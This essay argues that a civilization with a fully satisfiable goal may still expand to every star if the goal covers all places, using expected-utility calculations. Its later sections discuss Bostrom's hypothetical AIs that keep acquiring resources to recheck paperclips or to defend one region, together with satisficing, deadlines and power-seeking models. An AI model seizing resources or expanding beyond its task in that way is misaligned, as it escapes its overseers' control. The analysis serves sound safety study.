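# Bounded Goals of Universal Scope: How a Goal That Can Be Fully Met May Still Require Reaching Every Star

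## Why civilizations with modest wants are expected to stay at home

The stay-at-home argument holds that a technologically advanced civilization with modest wants will settle its own planetary system, and perhaps a few neighbouring ones, then stop, even if it could go much further. People have mostly debated it in connection with the Fermi paradox, which is that the Galaxy is old enough for a civilization to have crossed it many times, yet nobody has found a trace of a visitor. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) recounts Michael Hart's 1975 calculation that probes moving at a tenth of the speed of light could spread through the whole Galaxy in as little as 650,000 years. One explanation for their absence is that the civilizations able to send them saw no point in it. The argument applies equally to humanity's descendants, so it has some interest even if there are no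 aliens.

In steps, it goes like this:

1. One star system, or a handful, holds enough matter and energy to meet a civilization's wants, fully or very nearly.
2. Beyond that amount, more resources add little or nothing that the civilization values.
3. Spreading to other stars has some cost and some risk.
4. So the civilization has no reason to spread.

### Goals, utility and having enough

Here, the agent is a whole civilization, and its goal is the state of the world its choices aim at. Treating a civilization as one agent is a simplification, because real civilizations contain people who want different things, but it is a common one. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) also make it in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. When an agent can't be sure what an action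 will lead to, it can multiply the utility of each possible result by its probability and add up the products. The sum is the action's expected utility, $\sum_i p_i u_i$. Under the usual theory of rational choice, the agent should choose the action with the highest expected utility.

Utility is bounded if there is some number that no outcome can exceed. Let $n$ be the number of star systems a civilization controls, and suppose its utility is $u(n) = n/(n + 0.01)$, which stays below 1 however large $n$ gets. One system already gives about 0.99, so the remaining hundred billion or so in the Galaxy could together add less than 0.01. Values like these are satiable, meaning that a limited amount of resources satisfies them fully or almost fully. Suppose a second civilization has $u(n) = n$, so it values each new system as much as the last, and both civilizations can stake their home system on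 a chance to win the entire Galaxy. The satiable civilization should refuse unless its chance of winning is above about 99%. The other should accept even a one-in-a-billion chance, because a billionth of a hundred billion systems is a hundred systems, and it risks only one.

Bounded utility isn't enough to keep a civilization at home, though. If $u(n) = n/(n + 10^{10})$, where utility never passes 1, a single system yields only about a ten-billionth, and a civilization would need ten billion systems to get halfway to the bound. The stay-at-home argument also requires that local resources be enough to bring utility close to its bound.

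### Why wants might be modest

The most concrete support comes from estimates of energy use. *Detectability of Solar Panels as a Technosignature* (Kopparapu et al., 2024) examines whether a telescope could detect solar panels on a distant planet, and estimates how many panels a thriving civilization would need. Supporting 30 billion people at a high standard of living, with panels no better than today's, would require covering 8.9% of Earth's land, about the area of China and India combined. These people would use less than a two-thousandth of the energy in the sunlight that reaches the planet, and a far smaller fraction of the Sun's total output. The paper concludes that civilizations "may not be compelled to expand for reasons of subsistence".

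The estimate assumes that people will want roughly what a comfortable person wants today. Kopparapu and colleagues project that if energy use instead kept growing at 2.6% a year, humanity would be consuming the equivalent of all the sunlight falling on Earth by 2377. The estimate therefore depends a good deal on whether wants level off. The researchers lean towards thinking that life takes what it needs for a good existence rather than everything available, but they present this as a question for ecologists as much as astronomers.

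There is some evidence that humans benefit less from additional resources as they grow richer. In *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, Vallstrom (2024) collects findings that well-being rises roughly with the logarithm of income, and that rich countries are often past the point where using more resources does much for their inhabitants. He suggests that there may therefore be no incentive to colonize whole galaxies. However, a logarithm keeps rising without limit, even though it rises ever more slowly. Each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of utility, so going from one star system to a hundred billion adds that amount eleven times. A civilization with logarithmic returns stays at home only if the effort or danger of spreading outweighs this gain, whereas a civilization whose utility is already at its maximum gains nothing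 from new resources, however easy they are to obtain.

Corbet (2025) argues in *A Less Terrifying Universe?* that boredom and fear will eventually lead a civilization to stop exploring. Transporting goods between stars is unlikely to be profitable, so in his view the benefit of exploring must be knowledge. Most stars are small red dwarfs, and a civilization that has visited many thousands of them will probably learn little from the next thousand. Meanwhile, every additional probe might malfunction and turn destructive. The argument seems plausible for a civilization that explores out of curiosity, but we can conclude little from it about one with a reason to visit dull stars.

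### Ćirković on the missing motive

In *Against the Empire* (2008), the Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković makes a more general argument about motive by contrasting two simplified models. An "empire-state" spreads through a large volume of space and uses whatever it finds there. A "city-state" stays mainly in its own planetary system and tries to do more with what it has, partly because a civilization spread over light years has trouble communicating internally.

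Ćirković thinks most people picture the empire-state because they assume advanced civilizations will keep the drives of biological life. Living things fill every niche they can because natural selection favoured ancestors who did. Humans colonized the Earth under the same pressures, which included competition, the urge to leave many descendants and the need for land to feed them. But he expects advanced civilizations to be postbiological, for example minds running on computers, with no genes to pass on and no rival species to crowd out. He also thinks that better manufacturing removes the economic need for new territory, and that the religious fervour and sense of moral superiority that drove some past conquests are unlikely to last. Even the death of the home star needn't force a move, since fusion releases less than 1% of a star's mass as usable energy, and the gravitational field of the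 burnt-out remnant holds at least ten times more.

Ćirković aims part of this argument at technological optimists who explain human expansion by evolution and then assume that expansion will continue after evolution has stopped. The argument is strong against them but weaker as a prediction, because removing the old motives doesn't show that no new ones will appear. Ćirković himself supplies a possible new motive when he borrows the historian Steven Dick's idea that improving knowledge and intelligence is the central driving force of cultural evolution. It isn't obvious that a civilization with that aim would ever have enough computing power.

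Others have reached similar conclusions by considering artificial intelligence. Martin Rees and Mario Livio, quoted in *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*, write that posthuman evolution "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all", which is a much weaker claim than that it won't be. Sergey Popov argued in 2026 that civilizations will hand their largest decisions to AI, and that a rational AI would drop any expansion whose main appeal was prestige or romance. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, accepts the point about prestige but replies that what counts as rational depends on the goal. That reply seems right, and it also applies to Ćirković's argument.

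### Replicating probes

Ćirković also doubts that interstellar expansion will ever take few resources. Many of his opponents disagree because of one hypothetical technology, the self-replicating probe, or von Neumann probe, named after the mathematician whose theory of self-copying machines lies behind it. This uncrewed spacecraft would arrive at a star, mine an asteroid or a moon, build copies of itself from the material, and launch them towards further stars, where they would do the same. If every probe makes two copies, the thirty-seventh generation has about 137 billion members, more than one for each star in the Galaxy by the usual rough count. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) notes that the spread continues despite failures as long as the probes copy themselves faster than they break down. According to Olson (2015), in *Homogeneous cosmology with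 aggressively expanding civilizations*, the civilization itself needs to build exactly one probe, provided that it carries good enough instructions.

Nobody has built a self-replicating probe. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) describes a small spacecraft, based on current and near-term technology, that could reproduce an estimated 70% of its own mass, with microchips and other fine electronics supplied from home. In the 1980s, Carl Sagan and William Newman objected to the whole idea because probes that copied themselves without limit would be a menace, but designers could cap the number of copies or have each probe wait for permission. A probe can also stay in a star system to watch or act without using much of the system's resources, taking only enough material for a few copies.

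If such machines are feasible, the resources needed for expansion are no longer a good reason to stay at home, and the argument has to rest on the claim that there is nothing to gain by leaving.

### The case that more is nearly always better

Sandberg and his co-authors deny that claim for most civilizations. One of them is Ćirković, who had made the case for the city-state nine years earlier. They assume that "nearly all goals benefit from more resources", because valuable states of the world have to be made of something. More matter and energy can support more happy minds, or more computing and storage for a civilization that seeks knowledge. Even a civilization that values certain activities for their own sake needs resources to carry them out. On this view, a civilization should gather as much as it can, whatever it ultimately cares about.

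"That Is Not Dead Which Can Eternal Lie" proposes that advanced civilizations might lie dormant until the universe has cooled, because computing can take up to $10^{30}$ times less energy at low temperatures. At that ratio, the Earth's mass, used as fuel late enough, would power more computation than the mass of the entire observable universe would today. The paper's examples all concern goals with no natural stopping point, but it acknowledges in a footnote that the cooling makes life easy for "stay at home" civilizations, which have bounded utility functions that local resources can eventually satisfy. It adds that such civilizations would run a risk from expansive neighbours, and that their existence wouldn't explain the Fermi paradox, because it wouldn't stop impatient civilizations from expanding.

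The stay-at-home argument can resolve the Fermi paradox only if it holds for practically every civilization. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) calculates that if one star in about $10^{16}$ had ever given rise to a wave of self-spreading technology moving at a tenth of the speed of light, such waves would by now have filled over 99.9% of the universe. He cites Jason Wright and colleagues, who use the term "monocultural fallacy" for explanations that need every civilization to choose alike. Corbet concedes that this may be the weakest part of his own account. But the argument also includes a narrower claim, that any particular civilization with satiable values would stay at home, and the existence of greedier civilizations doesn't refute that.

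### From wanting little to wanting only what is near

The narrower claim also has a gap. Ćirković in 2008 and Sandberg and colleagues in 2017 disagree about how much a civilization would want, but both treat expansion as mainly a way to get resources, so a civilization that already has enough stays where it is. The footnote about "stay at home" civilizations contains the inference in a single clause: a civilization with a bounded utility function will remain in its local environment. This inference needs the further premise that what the civilization wants depends only on what happens near it.

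Many ordinary goals break that premise. For example, a government may want no landmines left anywhere in its country. This goal is bounded, because once every mine is gone, spending more on clearance achieves nothing. Yet the clearance teams have to sweep every field where a mine might lie, including those that turn out to be empty, and they can't stop at the edge of the capital just because people there have enough to eat.

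A goal has universal scope when its fulfilment depends on what happens everywhere, and local scope when it depends only on a limited region. Kopparapu and colleagues limited their claim with the phrase "for reasons of subsistence", and subsistence has local scope. Ćirković's contented city-states keep interstellar probes and monitors out in the Galaxy. He counts this as staying at home, which is fair if the question is who uses the resources of distant stars, but he partly concedes that a contented civilization would have machines there.

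Three examples show how a goal that can be fully met may still require reaching distant stars. A civilization might want to end suffering throughout the universe, which would give it a reason to reach any world where something suffers, however comfortable its own people were. It might want to enforce a rule everywhere, such as a ban on launching replicating probes, which would fail if anyone in one distant star system broke it. Or it might want to confirm that no threat to it exists anywhere, and would then have to check even the stars that turn out to hold nothing.

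## Two separate limits: how much value and how much space

A goal may limit how much value can be gained, how much of space it concerns, or both. The stay-at-home argument does not distinguish between these limits. A goal like ending suffering everywhere has a limit on value but none on space. With exact definitions of both limits, it's possible to calculate what a civilization with such a goal gains from each further star it visits.

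### Value functions with a maximum

Let $w$ be a complete possible history of the universe, and let $V(w)$ be the value a civilization assigns to it. The function $V$ is bounded above if it never exceeds some number $M$, and it has a maximum if at least one possible history also reaches $M$. A function can be bounded above without having a maximum. For example, the satiable civilization's utility, $n/(n+0.01)$, gets ever closer to 1 but never reaches it, so another star system is always a tiny improvement. A goal can be fully achieved only if its value function has a maximum, and the term "bounded goal" refers only to goals of this kind.

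Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about AI safety, gives a simple example. In Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice story, Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broomstick's utility is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 pm and 0 otherwise. A few buckets of water are enough to reach the maximum utility of 1.

A value function can have no maximum and still give every outcome a finite value. A discussion under the blog post *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, which defends bounded utility, uses the example of valuing a universe by its number of paperclips. Any number of paperclips is finite, but a universe with one more would always be better.

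The same post calls a utility function bounded only if it has a minimum as well as a maximum. Only the maximum matters for deciding when a civilization has finished, and a goal can have a maximum without a minimum. Reducing suffering is the main example. If $S(w)$ is the total suffering in a history, then $V(w) = -S(w)$ can't rise above zero, because there can't be less than no suffering. But it can fall without limit, because for any history with suffering, another could contain twice as much.

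*Minimalist axiologies and positive lives* (Ajantaival, 2021) describes a family of ethical views with this structure. On these views, one outcome is better than another only if it contains less of something bad, such as pain, craving or frustrated preferences. Ajantaival illustrates this by imagining the creation of a sealed box that has no effect on anything outside it. The box can't have positive value on these views, whatever it contains, so adding a galaxy of blissful people to a universe without suffering wouldn't improve it. Friendship, health, knowledge and resources still have value to the extent that they prevent suffering, until there is none left to prevent.

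A value function could also have a minimum, so that past some point further suffering made almost no difference. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how good the long-term future could be, finds this implausible. If the world were already close to the minimum, such a view could imply that we should add any amount of suffering in exchange for a small amount of something good. This is a strong objection, but without a minimum, a world can fall any distance below the maximum. Knowing that a goal has a maximum therefore doesn't tell us how much work is left.

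### The region a goal depends on

The second definition concerns places. A goal depends on a place if $V$ ranks some possible history above another that differs from it only in what happens at that place. These places make up the goal's region, which is limited for a goal with local scope and includes every place for one with universal scope.

The region of the broomstick's goal is the cauldron. Events elsewhere could crack the cauldron or cut off the water supply, but two histories in which the cauldron ends up equally full have the same value, whatever else happens in them. Forethought similarly separates causes from value, noting that the usefulness of producing something in one region often depends on supply and demand in others, even if each region's value counts independently in the end. A government that cares only about its own citizens may send ships to protect a distant trade route,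 but its reason to do so disappears if the citizens stop needing the trade.

A goal's region can also include places where there is nothing. Just as the goal of clearing a country's landmines depends on its fields without mines, the goal of having no suffering anywhere depends on lifeless star systems, because any suffering there would mean the goal was not met.

The two definitions give four combinations:

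| | Local scope | Universal scope |
|---|---|---|
| **Value has a maximum** | A full cauldron | No suffering anywhere |
| **Value has no maximum** | Ever better art on Earth | As many paperclips as possible |

Much of the debate about modest and greedy civilizations compares goals like filling a cauldron, which are limited in both value and space, with goals like making paperclips, which are limited in neither. Ćirković's city-state has enough and cares only about its own planetary system, while the civilizations that Sandberg and colleagues had in mind could always use more and would take it from anywhere. The city-state may stay home because its goal is local, but since the two cases differ in both limits, it's easy to conclude that it stays home because it has enough.

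The other two combinations show that the limits are independent. A civilization devoted to making ever better art on Earth is never satisfied. It might well import materials or computing power, but it doesn't care about what happens at distant stars for its own sake. A civilization that wants no suffering anywhere can be completely satisfied, but it cares about what happens at every star.

### Arbital's three limits

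Arbital's definition of a "Task" limits value, space and time. A Task is a goal that an AI can achieve as fully as possible with limited effort, in a limited part of space and a limited time. The idea is that an AI would be easier to make safe if its goals were Tasks, because its work would end. Making as many paperclips as possible isn't a Task, because a paperclip counts wherever and whenever it exists, and more effort produces more of them. Filling the cauldron by 1 pm looks like a Task, unless the broomstick keeps pouring because it isn't certain the cauldron is full.

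A goal can meet any of these conditions and fail another. Keeping the cauldron full forever concerns one small place but has no end in time. Making the best possible painting on Earth by the end of the century has limits in space and time, but there may always be a better painting that would have taken more effort. Having no suffering anywhere at noon on a particular date has a limit in time but no limit in space.

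Whether that last goal takes a limited amount of effort is harder to say. If there are finitely many places to deal with, a finite amount of work will finish the job and further effort will achieve nothing, as with the cauldron but not the painting. But the work grows with the number of places. Forethought estimates that humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies containing $10^{22}$ stars. If every star needed a one-tonne probe, the probes together would weigh more than the Earth. They could build themselves almost entirely from material found on the way, so their mass doesn't show that the project is impossible, but "limited effort" is an odd description of it.

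### Maximums that come from physics

One might object that the bottom row of the table is empty, because everything in a finite universe has a maximum. *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* (Sandberg and Manheim, 2021) argues that no decision can create infinite value unless present physics is badly wrong. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, even light sent out now could reach only a finite region. That region contains a finite amount of matter, usable for a finite time, and any volume of space can hold only a limited amount of information. The matter within reach therefore has only finitely many distinguishable arrangements, and one of them must be at least as good as all the others.

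The argument seems right, given the physics, but it gives us a different kind of maximum. Sandberg and Manheim calculate that the mass of the Milky Way would make about $2 \times 10^{43}$ bananas. A civilization that valued bananas without limit but couldn't leave the Galaxy would have to stop at that number, having used up the whole Galaxy. If it then came across another galaxy, it would turn that into bananas too, whereas the broomstick would have no use for another galaxy once its cauldron was full.

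The paper makes the same point about economic growth. Growth of 2% a year for 100,000 years would multiply the world's output by $10^{860}$, but the volume that a civilization can reach grows at most with the cube of time, so growth at that rate has to stop. It stops because the civilization runs out of material, and everybody may still want more. Predicting that such a civilization will act as if it were satisfied would be a serious mistake, because a maximum that comes only from physics is a reason to collect everything within reach.

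The civilization that wants no suffering anywhere would also have reason to travel as far as it could, but it wouldn't need to use what it found. It would only need a presence in each star system, meaning machines that can observe or act there. If a system contained only rock and gas, the civilization could leave it as it was.

Sandberg and Manheim also consider an uncompromising form of negative utilitarianism, the family of ethical views on which reducing suffering is the only or overriding aim. In this form, any state without suffering is infinitely better than any state with some. Finite numbers can represent this ranking in a finite universe. Suppose the other good things in a world are worth at most $M$ in total, and a world gets an extra $M+1$ if it contains no suffering. A world with no suffering and nothing else good then scores $M+1$, while a world with any suffering scores at most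 $M$. This is a two-level version of the paper's method, which works for any finite number of levels.

So even an absolute priority on ending suffering fits ordinary expected utility, with a finite maximum. But the extra $M+1$ is added only when the last instance of suffering disappears, so removing half of the suffering in the universe adds none of it.

### What the limit applies to

The stay-at-home argument usually assumes that the value function levels off as the civilization itself controls more resources. It could instead level off as the total amount of good in the universe grows, and Forethought argues that this makes a large difference.

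Suppose value is $T/(T+1)$, where $T$ is the number of flourishing star systems anywhere. If no others exist, a civilization's first system adds 0.5 and its hundredth about 0.0001, so it has little reason to keep expanding. If a million systems are already flourishing elsewhere, its first adds very little, but its hundredth adds 99.98% as much as the first, because the curve is almost straight over such a short stretch. Forethought thinks the real universe is probably like this, because it may extend far beyond what we can observe and contain a vast number of other civilizations. In such a universe, a civilization that valued the good of the whole would hardly run into diminishing returns at home, even if its value function had an upper bound.

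To get diminishing returns back, the limit has to apply to the difference the civilization makes. Forethought points out that such a civilization might then reject an option that was at least as likely as the chosen one to reach any given level of total value, and more likely to reach some levels. This is a problem for an impartial ethical theory, but less of one for the stay-at-home argument, because a civilization with modest wants may care about its own people and have no view on the total.

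Forethought then looks at how a view with a limit might combine good and bad. One method is to add up everything good and apply a limit to the sum, do the same for everything bad, and combine the results. On this method, a pleasant society in one solar system might get more than halfway to the upper limit for good. If bad things count symmetrically, one solar system's worth of them also gets more than halfway to the limit for bad. If a civilization spread over $10^{22}$ stars devoted one part in $10^{22}$ of its resources to something terrible, it would therefore achieve less than half of the value available to it.

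On this view, it's easy to have enough good but very hard to have little enough bad. Forethought is writing about bad things that humanity's own future might contain, and a person could accept the calculation without caring about suffering on planets that humans had nothing to do with. Still, the same set of values can include both modest wants and a demanding attitude to suffering, and that attitude doesn't have to come from a separate enthusiasm for space travel.

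### "At least one somewhere" and "none anywhere"

Goals with universal scope can differ in their logical form. The goal "somewhere there is at least one safe archive of our knowledge" can be written as $\exists x\, A(x)$, where $A(x)$ means "there is a safe archive at $x$". The goal "nowhere is there any suffering" can be written as $\neg \exists x\, S(x)$, where $S(x)$ means "there is suffering at $x$". This second formula is equivalent to $\forall x\, \neg S(x)$, a statement about every place.

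One safe archive is enough to make the first statement true, whatever happens elsewhere. Suffering in any one place makes the second statement false, so its truth depends on every place.

By the definition above, the archive goal has universal scope, because an archive at any star would fulfil it if there were no others. But a civilization can fulfil it without leaving home, so universal scope alone doesn't give a civilization a reason to travel. It also matters whether conditions somewhere far away can leave the goal unmet when everything at home is as the goal requires.

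Economists classify goods that many people produce together in a similar way. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out that the amount of a public good needn't be the sum of everyone's contributions. It may equal the smallest contribution, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain, or the largest, as when a single success secures the prize. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates this with a city's defences. The strength of a wall may depend on the total effort of its builders. If the wall varies in height, its lowest point may determine whether the city falls. If there are several walls, perhaps only the highest matters.

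Varian and Hirshleifer are mainly interested in whether people will leave the work to others, a problem that doesn't arise for a single civilization acting as one agent. But the ways of combining many parts into a whole carry over. An additive goal sums over places, like total effort:

$$V = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i,$$

where $s_i$ is the amount of suffering at place $i$. Each place contributes independently of the rest. An all-or-nothing goal is like the lowest point of the wall, with $V = 1$ if every $s_i$ is zero and $V = 0$ otherwise. The archive goal resembles the case of several walls.

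In practice, the first two differ in whether success in one place can make up for failure in another. *All It Takes Is One* (2021) reports an experiment in which groups had to reach a threshold without knowing exactly where it lay. This uncertainty was particularly damaging when the lowest contribution decided the outcome, because nobody could compensate for a member who gave too little. When contributions were summed, the uncertainty had no effect on how much people gave. The experiment was about cooperation, but the inability to compensate comes from the rule itself. A civilization with an all-or-nothing goal can't make up for one neglected star by taking extra care over the other 999, whereas one with an additive goal can do so by ending an equal amount of suffering somewhere else.

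"End suffering everywhere" could be either an all-or-nothing goal or an additive one. Both versions reach their maximum in exactly those histories without any suffering, but they rank all other histories differently. The all-or-nothing version has the unattractive consequence that if suffering at one star is certain to continue, a billion more worlds of suffering don't make the outcome any worse. This is a severe case of Forethought's objection to a minimum, since a single instance of suffering is enough to reach the minimum. The additive version therefore seems to explain better why suffering matters, but the all-or-nothing version suits some other aims. For example, if one runaway probe could eventually consume the Galaxy, a single violation might make a ban on launching such probes fail completely.

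### A thousand stars

Suppose a civilization can visit 1,000 stars. Each star independently has a 1% chance of having suffering on one of its planets, and the amount of suffering is the same wherever it occurs. Visiting a star ends any suffering there and otherwise has no effect.

Under the additive goal, if the suffering at one star counts as one unit, every visit from the first to the thousandth is worth $0.01 \times 1 = 0.01$ units in expectation. The expected total suffering starts at 10 units and falls by 0.01 with each visit until it reaches zero.

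Under the all-or-nothing goal, the civilization succeeds only if every star it has not visited happens to be free of suffering. After $k$ visits, that chance is

$$P(k) = 0.99^{\,1000-k}.$$

Engineers use the same rule for a machine that fails if any part fails. *Reliability* (2002), a textbook chapter from the University of Texas, applies it to a stereo system whose CD player, amplifier and two speakers must all work. Each is at least 97% reliable, but the chance that all four work is only about 92%. With 1,000 stars, the civilization's chance of success if it stays at home is about 0.00004, even though it expects 990 of them to be free of suffering.

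The next visit raises the chance of success by $0.01 \times 0.99^{\,999-k}$, which grows as the work proceeds:

| Stars already visited | Additive: value of next visit | All-or-nothing: chance of success so far | All-or-nothing: value of next visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.00004 | 0.0000004 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.00007 |
| 900 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.004 |
| 990 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 |
| 999 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

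The last visit is worth about 23,000 times as much as the first because the other 999 stars no longer prevent complete success. The thousandth star itself is no different from the others. (The two value columns use different units, the suffering at one star and complete success, so values can be compared only within a column.)

A civilization with this goal could easily make the mistake of judging each visit separately. Suppose each visit uses up 0.0005 of value, on a scale where complete success is worth 1. The first visit then uses up over a thousand times the value it gains, so a civilization making this mistake would never set out. But all 1,000 visits together use up 0.5 and raise the chance of success from almost nothing to certainty, so the whole project is worth doing. If each visit used up 0.002, the project would use up 2 and the civilization should stay at home. When every visit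 uses up the same amount, stopping partway is never the best plan. With the additive goal, the civilization can judge each visit separately, and a visit is worth making whenever it uses up less than 0.01 units.

Now suppose the goal is to have at least one safe archive, and each archive has a 99% chance of surviving, again independently. The first archive is worth 0.99. The second matters only if the first is lost, so it adds $0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.0099$, a hundredth as much. The third adds a hundredth of that. With $n$ archives, the chance that at least one survives is $1 - 0.01^n$, which is 99.9999% for three. A civilization with only this goal would probably stop after a few archives, long before it had put one at every star.

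### Where the example could go wrong

The figures assume that archives fail independently, and *Reliability* gives an example of how such an assumption can be wrong. A spacecraft carries three identical computers so that it can survive the failure of one, but if all three run a program with the same error, the extra computers don't help. Extra archives likewise wouldn't protect against a design flaw they all share.

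For suffering, the more important problem is that visits provide information. Suppose there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 stars have suffering and a 99% chance that none does. Before anybody leaves, each visit still has the same expected value under the additive goal. But if the civilization finds no suffering at the first star, it knows there is none at the other 999 and can stop. A less extreme version seems quite realistic. A civilization that wasn't sure of the 1% figure would lower its estimate after several hundred stars without suffering, and further visits would then be worth less to it. But suffering could just as well turn out to be more common than expected, which would make further visits worth more.

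The goal might also allow exceptions. *Reliability* describes systems that work as long as some minimum number of their parts do, such as a spacecraft that needs two of its three computers to work. If each computer is 90% reliable, the spacecraft has a 97.2% chance of success. A civilization might be content with suffering at no more than 20 of its 1,000 stars. If it expects about ten to have any, it has a better than 99% chance of meeting its goal without sending a probe. Such a goal concerns every star but gives the civilization hardly any reason to visit one. The all-or-nothing goal gives it more reason to do so because it allows no exceptions.

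An all-or-nothing goal would also be impossible to achieve if it covered suffering in regions that nothing can reach, so it makes sense as a guide to action only if it is limited to places the civilization can influence. Sandberg and Manheim think that anything outside those places is irrelevant to decisions anyway.

A civilization won't necessarily stay at home just because its goal has a maximum. In the usual picture of a satisfied civilization, the first star system supplies nearly all the value, but a maximum doesn't guarantee that the value curve has this shape. For an additive goal to end suffering, the curve is a straight line up to the maximum, while for the all-or-nothing version it is nearly flat at first and steepest at the end. In both cases, the maximum itself doesn't weaken the reason to continue until the last of the 1,000 stars has been visited, when that reason disappears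 completely.

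## Local goals that lead outward for other reasons

A civilization could also send probes across the Galaxy to serve a local goal. Distant stars would then matter to it only as a means, because they supply material or help keep its home safe. The best-known examples come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's writing on superintelligence, a hypothetical machine intelligence far beyond any human's. In one, a machine makes a fixed number of paperclips and then never finishes checking them. In the other, a superintelligence cares about a single small region and collects the resources of the rest of the universe for its benefit. An outside observer might mistake either for a civilization with a universal goal, since replicating probes would leave in every direction.

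### The machine that keeps checking

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to check that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications, correct any mistakes, and then test them again. Each round of tests is less useful than the one before, but the agent keeps testing, and keeps acquiring resources for more tests, as long as no other action has a higher expected utility.

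Bostrom returned to the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, this time with an AI told to make a million paperclips. John Danaher's commentary on the book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies quotes the central premise that a sensible AI would never assign zero probability to having failed, because its evidence comes through senses that could be wrong. If the order is for at least a million paperclips, the AI can keep making extra ones in case some don't count. If the order is for exactly a million, extra paperclips would spoil the result, so the AI counts and inspects instead, and builds bigger computers to look for mistakes it hasn't thought of.

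Mickey Mouse's broomstick has the same problem, and its goal is simple enough to calculate with:

1. Because the broomstick's utility is 1 if the cauldron is full by 1 pm and 0 otherwise, the expected utility of a plan is just the probability that the plan leaves the cauldron full.
2. After a few buckets, the cauldron looks full. But the broomstick's cameras might be faulty or its memory corrupted, so it puts the probability at 0.999.
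3. Another bucket would help in some of the cases where the broomstick is wrong. Suppose it removes half of the remaining doubt. The probability rises to 0.9995.
4. After $k$ extra buckets, the probability is $1 - 0.001/2^k$. Each bucket adds half as much as the one before, but none adds zero.
5. The utility function contains nothing about wet floors, so pouring costs nothing, and the broomstick has no reason to stop before 1 pm.

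The broomstick's utility has a maximum, but its expected utility has only an upper bound that no plan reaches, because adding another bucket makes any plan slightly better. An agent with a bounded goal can therefore keep working indefinitely if it maximizes expected utility and is never certain of success.

The argument depends heavily on extra effort using up no utility, as Bostrom acknowledges. Suppose the paperclip machine sees a one-in-a-million chance that its batch is faulty, and each test removes half of the remaining doubt. If each test also uses up a trillionth of a unit of utility, the twentieth test is no longer worth running. For the machine to keep testing forever, the utility used up by each test would have to shrink as fast as the benefit. A civilization with any other use for its time would also have a reason to stop, just as a person with other things to do has a reason not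 to recount their savings all day.

### Thresholds and deadlines

A simple remedy is to change the decision rule to satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for taking an option that is good enough, as people often do. A satisficing broomstick might accept any plan with at least a 95% probability of filling the cauldron. Its first few buckets already make that 99.9% likely, so it can stop.

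According to the IEET commentary, Bostrom doesn't think this makes an AI safe, because nothing guarantees that it will choose a modest way of reaching 95%. Flooding the workshop also passes the threshold. Danaher admits that he doesn't know what to make of such remote possibilities. Bostrom's reply matters a good deal for designing an AI, but less for explaining why a civilization would expand, because a threshold allows excess but removes the reason for it. A civilization that satisfices has no need to search the Galaxy for a more reliable way to meet its goal.

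*Superintelligence 12* (2014), Katja Grace's notes for a reading group on the book, lists other preferences that make vast preparations less attractive, including risk aversion, short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil. Some people hope to make AI safer by giving it narrowly scoped goals, which ask for a limited amount of something, rather than broadly scoped ones like making as many paperclips as possible. (Narrow scope isn't the same as local scope, since a million paperclips could be anywhere.) But a time limit is particularly important, because without one the AI could still endlessly check whether it had met its goal.

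The philosopher Dmitri Gallow gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. He argues that hoarding resources would be irrational for the AI, because it would only delay the milk. However, the AI could deliver the milk first and then turn the Earth into computers to confirm the delivery. The goal "Deliver a quart of milk in the next ten minutes" avoids this, because after ten minutes the AI has either succeeded or failed. Bostrom notes that, in the standard model, information that will never affect a decision has no value, and a test can't lead to any correction after the deadline. A deadline also limits how far away resources can be useful. Even at the speed of light, a probe would need about eight and a half years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun and send something back, so an AI with an earlier deadline has no reason to launch one.

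It is less clear whether goals that repeat lead outward. Suppose a machine has to make ten million paperclips every year. It could take over the Earth to recount this year's output, but that might provoke human resistance or set off some unforeseen disaster. Either seems more likely to ruin next year's production than a counting error that has survived thousands of recounts. This is a good reason for restraint on an inhabited planet, but a weaker one in empty star systems, where there is nobody to provoke. The machine also has a reason to defend its factory, since the factory must run every year.

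### Harvesting the cosmos for one small region

Bostrom's other agent cares only about what happens in a small volume of space, such as its home planet, but he argues that it would still have reasons to gather resources from everywhere else. It could use them to build computers that find better ways to use what is in the region, and to build stronger defences around the region. A single replicating probe could start the expansion, so the extra resources needn't be worth much to justify it. Bostrom expects acquiring more to keep getting easier, and thinks the process might continue indefinitely even with steeply diminishing returns.

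This is a bigger problem for the stay-at-home argument than the paperclips are, because almost any civilization will want its home to be safe, while few will care obsessively about a paperclip count.

Impatience wouldn't necessarily prevent the expansion either. A civilization that discounts the future exponentially places almost no value now on resources it will gain in a hundred million years, but it also places almost no value on the resources it would use to launch a probe then. Because discounting shrinks both, later launches can be as worthwhile as earlier ones.

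Bostrom says the conclusion applies most clearly to an agent that can expand using few resources and has no rivals of similar power. He also notes that a ruler unsure of its own stability might decline to develop technologies that could later help a rebellion. Self-replicating probes seem to be one such technology.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares built a mathematical model of resource gathering in 2015, which the Vanderbilt philosopher David Thorstad examines in detail. As Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, explains, the model divides the universe into regions, and the agent's total utility is the sum

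$$U = \sum_r U_r,$$

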